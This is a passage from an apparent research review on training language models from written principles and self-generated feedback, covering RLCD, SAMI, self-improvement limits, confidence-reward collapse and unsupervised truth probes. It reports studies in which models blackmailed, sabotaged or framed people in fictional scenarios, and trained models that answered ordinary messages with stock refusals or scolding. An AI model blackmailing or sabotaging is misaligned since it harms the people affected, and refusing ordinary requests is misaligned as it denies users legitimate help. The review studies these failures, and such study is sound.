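|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
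| Mistral 7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

With 250 queries per comparison, chance alone can shift a win rate by about three points, so who wrote the principles made no clear difference. We would expect this if the text points to a standard that the model being aligned already knows, because even a weak model can write the word "concise". The result might not hold for a standard that is hard to put into words.

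A third experiment trained Llama 3 70B on 15 summarizing principles and their opposites, including "talk like a pirate". When the models reasoned about the principles before writing, the trained model beat its base model in 68 per cent of cases with these principles, and in 67 per cent with five principles it had not trained on. Without this reasoning, the figures were 60 and 63 per cent. The model had become better at following principles in general, rather than learning any particular standard.

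SAMI needs at least a weak initial connection between the principles and the right behavior, and some base models may lack even that. In *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, Govande (2025) first tried to train Llama 3.1 8B on its own responses, but the base model gave too weak a signal, so Govande switched to responses from the instruction-tuned version. The model trained with SAMI then beat a model fine-tuned on the positive responses in 58 per cent of comparisons when the judge saw the principles. When the judge picked the better response without seeing the principles, the win rates among the trained models were all between 49 and 51 per cent.

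In another test, the principles were "Write in LaTeX", which concerns formatting, and "Think step by step". Training Mistral 7B with SAMI raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 1.1 points, while fine-tuning on the positive responses raised it by 3.2. Mutual information doesn't measure how important a distinction is, and Govande suspects that the objective gave both principles equal weight, although only one of them helps to solve problems.

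### Standards the model has never seen

A made-up standard is a good test of whether a text can specify how a model should behave, since pretraining cannot have supplied the content. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter of seven clauses for choosing which trading ship to send on a route. They trained base models on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and later fine-tuned them on sample decisions. The samples demonstrated five of the clauses, while the other two appeared only in the documents.

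The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, even when they had never seen the documents. For the other two, the documents raised the compliance rate from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' examples of these two clauses with descriptions of the same length. So text alone can teach a model part of a new standard, but examples work better.

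Examples can also override the text. In another experiment, the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice in every sample decision. The model trained on the charter documents followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases where the two conflicted. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 samples with decisions that put profit first, and the rate fell to 13 per cent. The model's answers to questions about the charter still showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of it as before.

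A language model wrote all the documents from a short specification, so they contained no more information about the charter than the specification did. The huge difference in size between the documents and the 164 samples is therefore misleading.

Longer training can instill arbitrary content. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution that ranked six cheeses common in America above six European ones. The model rarely preferred the higher-ranked cheeses before training and nearly always did afterwards. Claude models wrote documents and judged answers for this training, so it was far from feedback-free. Contrast pairs could probably transfer such a ranking too, if the model can follow the list when given it in the prompt.

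### From principles to decisions

Preference data and principles are two ways of recording a standard, and researchers have tried to turn one into the other. Inverse Constitutional AI summarizes thousands of human choices between pairs of responses in a few sentences. A language model proposes principles that might explain individual choices, and the method groups similar principles and keeps those that best predict the data.

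A list of principles loses much of the information in people's choices. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a model with such a list in its prompt reproduced 64.5 per cent of people's choices, averaged over three collections and six model set-ups. If the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, this accuracy recovers only about 0.06 bits of each one-bit label. However, even a perfect list would not recover everything, because people's choices are partly inconsistent.

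A single choice between two responses can also be explained by many different principles. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely asked for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. From the choice alone, a model might infer that people want more detail, but the annotator's written reason was that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English.

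The reverse step, from principles to decisions, is just as imprecise. Clifford and colleagues had a model either read a whole list of principles and choose a response, or judge the responses by each principle separately and take the majority verdict. The two procedures agreed in only 73 per cent of cases. Different models applying a single principle also agreed on the better response 73 per cent of the time, while the same model agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time. Rewriting the vaguer principles raised agreement between the two procedures to 78 per cent. When two principles conflict, the list doesn't determine which takes priority, so whoever applies it has to decide. RLCD and Constitutional AI leave this to a random draw, which gives every principle an equal chance.

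Principles can also come directly from the public. In Collective Constitutional AI, as Bell and colleagues describe it, participants propose principles and vote on them. Bell and colleagues' own method combines this kind of input with reasons annotators gave for particular choices. They used it to write a constitution of ten principles, wrote a second constitution of ten with Inverse Constitutional AI, and trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each.

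The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by the same amount on BBQ, a test of social bias. But their replies to 100 provocative prompts differed clearly.

| Theme in the replies | Constitution from reasons and stated values | Constitution from preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing harm or redirecting the user | 75% | 37% |
| Harmless resources and advice | 66% | 39% |
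| Harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |

The researchers coded the replies themselves and trained only one model per constitution, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The pattern still makes sense, because the preference labels behind one constitution came from ordinary requests. Only 2.5 per cent of the annotators' reasons touched on safety, compared with 10.7 per cent of the statements of values behind the other constitution. A constitution that never mentions safety does not guide the model towards it, and a test of general knowledge cannot detect the omission.

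### What people add besides the text

Developers also choose the queries, which determine which behaviors the training can affect. Bai and colleagues used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, along with many more that a model wrote in the same style. Kundu and colleagues had a model write 97,706 questions about problematic traits, based on 44 that people had written. When they kept the general principles but replaced narrower questions with this broader set, the preference model consistently got better at detecting harmful answers. So even the test of a single general principle relied on people's ideas about what might go wrong.

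Somebody also has to decide which of two opposed descriptions is the positive one. With RLCD's consistent pairs, this choice is a single bit of information, but it determines whether the trained model is harmless or harmful.

People then read the outputs and reword the text. Yang and colleagues cut politeness from RLCD's prompts, though they conceded that opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry" does make a reply trivially more harmless. The training had therefore followed the prompts, but the researchers wanted something else. Bai and colleagues found that models trained for too long scolded users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valued", so they rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. Maiya and colleagues likewise refined their constitutions after testing early models.

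Experts usually have to write rules, test them, observe failures and revise, according to *MAC* (2026), which describes a system that automates this process. Each revision may convey only a few bits, but it addresses exactly the points on which the model and the developer disagree.

Choices that the principles don't mention can matter too. Bai and colleagues put hand-written examples of criticisms, revisions and comparisons into the prompts. When the judging model reasoned before giving a verdict, they also limited its stated confidence to between 40 and 60 per cent, because the trained models otherwise gave more extreme responses. That limit affects how forcefully a model applies its principles.

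### Do reasons help?

The current constitution for Anthropic's Claude models is much longer than these lists. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, put it at 20,000 words and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. At four tokens for every three words and 15 bits per token, it can contain at most about 400,000 bits, ten times the maximum for 40,000 human comparisons. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the constitution's authors. The models' contributions can reflect Anthropic's intentions only to the extent that people guided or approved them.

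Anthropic expects the reasons in its constitution to make training more likely to produce good values. In principle, a reason can add information about cases that a rule doesn't cover. Suppose a rule requires a warning about mixing bleach and ammonia. If the reason is that users might breathe in the gas, the rule should also cover mixing bleach and acid, but if the reason is that the company fears lawsuits, the rule should also cover questions about faulty ladders.

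The best evidence that reasons help comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. The researchers then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, generated new answers, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers explained the model's values more often, and training on the best set of them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

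In an even more efficient set of examples, the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of these worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers and then rewrote each one with the relevant part of the constitution in its context. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, roughly 19 times the rate with it. The method is close to context distillation, and the result shows that a detailed text can contribute a great deal even when the model itself writes the training answers.

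In other experiments, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AI systems. After this training, the model resorted to blackmail in 19 per cent of cases, down from 65 per cent. But all these experiments varied the training answers or documents, and none compared a constitution that gives reasons with one that gives the same rules without them.

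Khursheed and colleagues made that comparison with gpt-oss-20b. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including honesty, avoiding harm and support for America. The first gave no reasons, and the second said only that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from support for America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. When asked about their choices, the models trained with the second and third constitutions gave the reasons they had learned. Yet the three models differed little in tests of misconduct, honesty and ability.

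Khursheed and colleagues note a different result in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), where explaining the values behind the rules made models less likely to reinterpret a rule as an excuse for breaking it. The results may differ because of the kind of reason given. National advantage is an unusual reason for honesty, and a model may have seen few texts that connect the two. If reasons also work partly by pointing to what a model already knows, a familiar reason should help more than one that the constitution has to explain from scratch. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model of one size on each constitution, so they could have missed a small benefit.

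## Where does self-improvement stop?

Self-improvement can stop for two reasons. The model may no longer be skilled enough to tell its better answers from its worse ones. Or it may be able to sort its answers by any standard it is given, but neither its weights nor the principle text determines which standard the developer means. Most measured ceilings reflect limits on skill, because they come from mathematics and puzzles, where everyone agrees on what counts as a right answer. There is less evidence about the second problem, and it consists mainly of comparisons with human judgements.

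### Judging better than answering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, divide self-improvement into three steps: a model writes many answers, scores them itself and trains on those with high scores. They measure the benefit of the scoring before any training takes place and call it the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that scores, and J is the average true quality of the answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. For example, suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 50 of these and 20 of the wrong ones. Then 71.4 per cent of the 70 accepted answers are right, so the gap is 11.4 points. If training reproduces the filtered answers perfectly, the next model is 11.4 points better. The relative gap divides this gain by the 40 points of possible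 improvement, which gives about 29 per cent.

Song and colleagues measured both gaps for base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 128 answers per question. When the models reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10, the relative gap in mathematics grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap had no such trend. Very small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B usually had no gap at all, although they solved some of the problems. When one model scored another's answers, a stronger scorer widened the gap and a stronger answerer narrowed it, probably because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot.

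Models could gain almost nothing from self-improvement on some tasks. The next table shows results for Qwen-2 models on trivia questions and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

| Model size | Trivia, accuracy | Trivia, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Recognizing the right answer to a trivia question takes the same knowledge as giving it, so checking doesn't help a model that lacks the fact. On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited from self-improvement, even though checking a grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning and planning, and that smaller models have probably seen mathematical checking in their pretraining text but not Sudoku checking.

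Repeated rounds soon stopped helping. For Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the gap on grade-school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. Some of the early improvement in the two smaller models came from putting answers in the required format. The models' answers also became less varied. The models solved more problems than before when given a few attempts, but fewer when given many. A likely reason is that the models failed to recognize rare correct answers, so the filter discarded them.

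This ceiling on skill isn't entirely fixed. Three ways of asking Qwen-2 72B to judge its mathematics gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised the gap to 3.7. A low measured gap may therefore mean that the researchers asked for the judgement in the wrong way, not that the model has no more knowledge to use.

### A curve that levels off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole course of such training with two equations. The "solver" is the model answering once. The "verifier" is the same model answering several times, discarding the answers it scores poorly and keeping the most probable of the rest. Each has an average uncertainty, U_s or U_v, which is the negative log-probability of its answers. Lower uncertainty counts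 as greater ability. If G = U_s − U_v is the gap between them, then

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

The gap drives both improvements, and the solver improves faster because α is larger than β. The constants k and b describe how strongly the gap drives training and how much of it remains at the end. The solution is an exponential curve that approaches the limit

U_s(∞) = [α U_v(0) − β U_s(0) + αb/k] / (α − β)

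Suppose b is zero, the solver starts at 10, the verifier starts at 8 (lower is better), and α is twice β. For every point the verifier improves, the solver improves by two. They meet at 6, and training stops. If the verifier had started at 7, they would have met at 4, so starting with a better verifier produces a better final solver.

Sun and colleagues fitted such curves to ten rounds of training for Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The curves explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30 to 45 per cent for competition mathematics and from 73 to 89 per cent for grade-school mathematics. Replacing some of the self-chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, added another 1.2 points on the competition problems but only 0.1 on the grade-school ones. DeepSeek-V3 itself scored 60 per cent on the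 competition problems and 91 per cent on the grade-school ones, so its answers could add little to the accuracy Phi-4-mini had already reached on the easier set.

The equations come from an analogy with potential energy in physics, not from an analysis of neural networks, and a flexible curve can easily fit ten points. A bigger problem is that they describe uncertainty rather than accuracy, so a model that grows more certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia could follow the same curve. Accuracy rose along with certainty in these experiments, but the equations don't guarantee that, and they can't represent a model that improves and then gets worse.

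### Gains followed by collapse

Models often get worse when they are rewarded for their own confidence. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with several rewards of this kind. One rewards an answer if it matches the model's most common answer. A perfect update then multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β), whether or not it is right. At β = 1, a most common answer that starts with a probability of 40 per cent rises to 64 per cent after one update and 83 per cent after two.

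A small Qwen3 base model trained on about 17,000 math problems at first did as well with this reward as with the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. tried five such rewards and tuned four settings for them, including the strength of the KL penalty. Nearly every combination eventually got worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because a model can easily predict text that repeats what it has just written.

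Results on single problems suggest why the early gains were limited. Training a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems changed the model's preferred answer from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found an even less impressive source for the early gains. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with confidence as the reward and sorted its answers to 500 competition problems by correctness and format. The table omits a few answers they did not classify.

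| | Before training | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 | 233 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 | 261 |

After 20 steps, a test that accepts only properly formatted answers would record a gain of 28 problems, but the model was solving no more than before training. After 40 steps it was solving 30 fewer. (Zhang and colleagues give the total solved at 40 steps as 235, but their separate counts add up to 261, and 235 is the number of wrong answers.) The model also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the model first stopped dithering and then stopped reconsidering. Models that had already learned to follow instructions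 gained little from the training, as one would expect if its main benefit was better formatting.

Another result from He and colleagues fits this explanation. They picked 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong, and trained the model to agree with that answer. It still improved on two separate sets of competition problems. The model can't have learned correct solutions from these rewards, so it probably learned something general, such as how to finish an answer properly. The model also went all 600 steps without collapsing when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it collapsed when trained on 512 or more. It changed much less overall when trained on the smaller sets.

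The number of training steps before a model collapses gives some indication of what it already knows. He et al. trained seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with true answers. When a model has good mathematical knowledge, its confident answers are more often right, so rewarding confidence helps for longer.

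More recent evidence weakens the claim by He and colleagues that collapse is inevitable. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) confirm that the simplest reward, average confidence, can cause collapse. Two of the three models they trained this way fell to zero accuracy on the validation problems while confidence rose. But the damage depended on which tokens they rewarded. Rewarding confidence only on the tokens where the model was most certain gave quick gains and then a sharp decline, whereas rewarding it on the least certain tokens preserved much more of the improvement.

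Their own method therefore compares answers at several levels of certainty. It excludes answers that are too short and rewards an answer only if it beats at least three quarters of the model's other eligible answers to the same question. The next table gives average accuracy on twelve math and science tests.

| Model | Before training | Selective confidence reward, end of training | True answers as reward, best point in training |
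|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

For two of the three models, a reward based entirely on the model's own probabilities worked better than one based on the true answers, and the gains lasted to the end of training. The largest gain probably depended heavily on skills the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved half of a set of competition problems but only a third of a much easier grade-school set. After training, it solved 80 per cent of the grade-school problems. Lu and colleagues show that better use of confidence can delay or prevent collapse over the length of training they tested, but they do not show that a model can keep improving forever.

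### What the alignment results of 2024 amount to now

Researchers had similar hopes for general assistants. The self-rewarding language models of 2024 scored their own responses to ordinary requests and trained on those scores, and each improved model then repeated the process. Song and colleagues note that this earlier work also stopped producing gains after two or three rounds. The gains from DLMA, the contrast-pair method that scores responses directly, also shrank, even though its scores come from opposed prompts rather than a verbal judgement.

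Another result from that year cast doubt on the value of judging itself. Open models commonly learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and then from preferences by the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with having GPT-4 write the answers too. They tested several open models by having a judge model compare their responses with those of an older version of GPT-3.

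For models first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, training on GPT-4's preferences usually raised the win rate by more than ten points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers instead did as well or better for every model, and adding GPT-4's preferences after that led to little or no improvement. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. This happened even though the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final test, which should have favored training on preferences.

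Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with 100 imaginary responses ranked from worst to best. The teacher's responses center on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. Preferences can teach the student to choose the best of its own responses, but the student rarely writes one as good as the teacher's, so it does better by copying the teacher. The range of responses the student tries limits how much it can improve. Training without an outside model has the same limit, but no teacher to copy.

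Later results make a strong teacher look less necessary. In 2025, Geng and colleagues used only pairs of answers from two small models to match a model trained with GPT-4o's judgements. Fully self-synthetic training, also from 2025, worked better for one Gemma model with its own judgements than with GPT-4o's. Both results concern general quality, and the models involved had already had some instruction training or learned from models that had. So the 2024 finding is still a reason for caution, because when feedback comes from a stronger model, an improvement may reflect that model's ability and not the feedback method. But the finding is no longer good evidence that learning from preferences needs a strong model.

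### How much of the raters' standard did RLCD recover?

None of these ceilings measures knowledge of the standard. RLCD comes closer to measuring it, because Yang and colleagues tested its preference models on 2,000 human-labeled comparisons that the models had not trained on. If a preference model agrees with the raters, it has learned something about their standard from the prompts and the pretrained model alone.

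If each response is equally likely to be the preferred one and the model makes both kinds of error equally often, an agreement rate of p corresponds to

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per comparison

A perfect model would supply one bit, and a coin toss would supply none. The table shows this formula's results for RLCD and the competing AI-feedback method.

| Preference model and size of the model that made its data | Harmlessness, agreement | Harmlessness, bits | Helpfulness, agreement | Helpfulness, bits |
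|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD, 7B | 52.4% | 0.002 | 64.4% | 0.06 |
| RLCD, 30B | 55.9% | 0.01 | 66.7% | 0.08 |
| AI feedback, 7B | 35.6% | 0.06 | 60.6% | 0.03 |
| AI feedback, 30B | 45.7% | 0.005 | 66.2% | 0.08 |

RLCD's preference models recovered some of what the raters meant by helpfulness but hardly anything of what they meant by harmlessness. With 2,000 comparisons, chance can easily move an agreement rate by a point, so the 52.4 per cent agreement on harmlessness is barely distinguishable from guessing. If each comparison supplied 0.01 bits, a hundred would supply about as much information as one error-free label.

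The 7B AI-feedback model's harmlessness result is more informative than either of RLCD's, even though the model agreed with the raters only 35.6 per cent of the time. Reversing its verdicts would raise agreement to 64.4 per cent, but someone would have to know that they need reversing.

These figures come from 2023 LLaMA models and are not an upper limit for all training of this kind. Wen and colleagues later reached 68 per cent, or about 0.1 bits, by searching for coherent labels with newer base models and no human labels, though on a different set of comparisons.

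Low agreement can also come from testing a model on unfamiliar text. DLMA's score, for example, worked well on a model's own pairs but not on responses from elsewhere. RLCD's preference models learned from a LLaMA model's contrast pairs but were tested on responses from an existing dataset. They may have learned more about harmlessness than their 55.9 per cent agreement suggests, but only for the kinds of response in their training pairs.

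### Are human labels the right yardstick?

Raters make mistakes, which lowers everybody's agreement with them. Suppose a rater applies the intended standard correctly 80 per cent of the time and a preference model does so with probability a, with independent errors. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

An agreement of 55.9 per cent then corresponds to an actual accuracy of about 60 per cent, and 66.7 per cent corresponds to about 78. Even a perfect model would agree with this rater only 80 per cent of the time. With this much noise, RLCD's helpfulness result would look quite good, but its harmlessness result would still look poor.

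Such noise is plausible. When Yang and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare the finished models' outputs, the two agreed on harmlessness in only 71 to 76 per cent of cases. The human raters had instructions to read carefully but not spend long on any response, and to go with their initial reaction. Quick reactions are reasonable for comparing two chatbots, but they are poor evidence of what someone would want after thinking about a difficult case.

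Agreement with labels is also a weak guide to how the trained model behaves. When Yang and colleagues gave the 30B judge in the AI-feedback method some worked examples, the resulting preference model agreed with the human harmlessness labels 57.0 per cent of the time, more than any of the models in the table. But the language model trained on it answered many different messages with nearly the same apology. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it replied that it was sorry and wasn't sure how it could help. GPT-4 still judged its replies more harmless than RLCD's in 58 per cent of comparisons. Without worked examples, the preference model agreed with the labels less often than chance, yet the language model trained on it gave reasonably harmless replies and didn't keep repeating an apology.

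More fundamentally, the labels reflect the raters' standard. If the raters want the model to refuse the question about mixing cleaning products and the developer wants it to answer with a warning, closer agreement with the raters is worse for the developer. Human labels are a fair test of whether a method has recovered the raters' standard. To test whether it has recovered the developer's, someone who knows what the developer wants would have to judge new cases, preferably ones on which reasonable standards differ.

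### Do ceilings in mathematics apply to values?

Limits such as three rounds or 1,000 steps probably don't carry over to other setups, because they depend on the model, the reward and the problems. Confidence rewards change as the model changes, so growing certainty reinforces itself. RLCD avoids this feedback loop by keeping its preference model fixed while the language model trains, but a fixed reward can still encourage stock apologies and other shortcuts.

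Differences between tasks are more informative about where self-improvement stops. Applying a detailed principle text to a complicated case is like checking a Sudoku grid, because the rules determine the answer. A model that can follow the rules reliably may recognize good responses that it seldom writes. Larger models should have an advantage here, and self-training could help them a lot. Inferring what a developer meant by "responsible response" is more like answering trivia, where even a 72-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from checking its answers.

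He and colleagues tested self-judging on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, but the rules of arithmetic determined whether they were correct, so it had a firmer standard than its own confidence. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights rose from just over 60 to more than 80 per cent without a collapse. The base model's results depended heavily on the wording of the judging prompt. A principle text can do for conduct what arithmetic does here only in cases where the text settles which conduct is right.

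Failure is also much easier to notice in mathematics, because researchers have an answer key. They often used it to choose the best stopping point. In training on conduct, the reward could rise throughout, as it did in the mathematics experiments, while the model drifted away from what the developer wanted without anyone noticing.

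## Can a model's own contrasts tell it which standard is right?

A contrast between two prompts gives training a scale from harmless to harmful answers, but somebody still has to decide which end is good. In RLCD, the developer decides by labeling one prompt positive and the other negative, and nothing later in the training can reveal a mistake in the labels.

The mathematics shows why. If response a has the preferred label and response b the rejected one, the preference model's loss is

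−log σ(r(a) − r(b))

Suppose somebody swaps all the labels. A model with the opposite scores, r′ = −r, then has the loss

−log σ(r′(b) − r′(a)) = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

which is exactly the same. A network can produce the opposite scores by reversing the signs of the weights in its last layer, so it fits the swapped labels just as well and predicts new swapped labels just as accurately. The language model then learns to give harmful answers, while its reward rises as it should.

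Reinforcement learning does treat the two ends differently, because the KL penalty depends on how far each target is from the base model. But the penalty only favors the end the base model already leans towards. In the earlier example with three responses, the base model gave more harmful answers than good ones, so at β = 1 the harmful target was slightly closer to it, with a KL divergence of 0.44, compared with 0.52 for the good target.

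Reversed labels also occur in practice, as with LLaMA-7B's verdicts on harmlessness in the RLCD experiments, and it took human labels to expose them.

Words can indicate which end of a contrast is the right one. Wen and colleagues' search for coherent labels relies on this, because the model has already learned how people use words such as "harmless" and "true". In one test, on common misconceptions, the researchers began the search with a handful of labels that were all wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately, whereas a method that couldn't tell the two ends apart should have settled on the reversed answers.

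So a pretrained model can find the end of the scale that people call harmless. The developer still has to decide whether to aim for harmless answers. That choice is usually obvious, but less so when both ends have merit, as with "cautious" and "forthcoming" answers about household chemicals. SAMI avoids the choice by training a model to follow either of two opposed principles, which leaves the decision to whoever writes the prompt.

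### A true-false direction without a sign

Research on what language models know ran into the same problem. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a method for finding which statements a model represents as true without using any right answers. It also works with pairs, but researchers write both halves by taking a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and attaching "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other.

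The model reads both statements, and a small classifier called a probe turns its activations into two probabilities of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" statement and p₋ for the "No" statement. Training the probe minimizes

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is zero if the probe assigns one of the statements a probability of zero, and it prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

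A probe that gives the two statements in a pair 0.9 and 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups, but can't identify which group is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities against the correct answers and kept the more accurate one. The probe's accuracy then averaged 71.2 per cent over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on correct answers.

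They also suggest a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups is the true one. If the probe puts two statements into opposite groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so the group that contains the "and" statement is the false group. This works in principle, but only if the model can evaluate combined statements. It also assumes that we know what "and" means, because if we swap true and false throughout logic, "and" and "or" trade places and all the rules still hold.

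One could try something similar with conduct. Most people would call an answer harmful if half of it were helpful and half harmful, so mixed answers might show which end of the scale is the harmful one. That would identify what "harmful" means, which pretrained models already know fairly well, but it wouldn't show that a developer should want the other end.

### Other features that pass the same test

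The sign is only one bit, and a developer can supply it easily. A more serious problem is that consistency doesn't single out truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe follows that property with zero loss. The table gives the probabilities (p₊, p₋) from three such probes.

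| Question | Probe for truth | Probe for falsehood | Probe for whether the question contains a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, the probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so all three probes are perfect by the method's own standard. A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Take any probe and any property, and wherever the two disagree about a question, subtract both of the probe's probabilities from one. The new probe follows the property, and its loss is the same as before. (This holds for a corrected version of the loss, because the original slightly favors low probabilities.)

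The theorems prove that such probes exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. A simple probe can't represent every property, and which property it learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which properties the probes would learn. They took movie reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the text. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, but many of them predicted perfectly which word had been added.

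In a more realistic version, the text said that Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have learned only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the statement. In another experiment, the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the probes matched her answers about companies but were accurate on other subjects, and they differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

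*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the difficulty to the original method's assumption that knowledge is the second most prominent difference between the statements. The most prominent difference, which a preliminary step removes, is that one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".

Contrast pairs for alignment are less prone to accidents like "Banana" because the two prompts name the quality that should differ. The problem with Alice applies more readily to alignment. Text on the internet comes from people with different politics, religions and cultures, and a model that predicts it well probably represents what many of these groups believe. Each group's view of right conduct can be internally consistent. A researcher can tell whether Alice is wrong about a review by reading it, but no similar check shows which group's view of conduct a developer ought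 to adopt.

### Can behavior reveal what people want?

One might hope to avoid the choice by studying how people behave and working out what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't settle this. They describe a person's behavior as the product of two things, a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions:

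π = p(R)

An observer sees only the behavior π and has to infer both R and p. Take a helpline worker who always adds a warning when customers ask about mixing cleaning products. At least three explanations fit:

- The worker wants customers to be safe and chooses the action that best achieves this.
- The worker wants customers to be hurt and always chooses the action that is worst at achieving this.
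- The worker wants nothing at all and gives warnings out of habit.

Observing the person more doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behavior is enough to prove this.

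Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help either. For any planner p, define a reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

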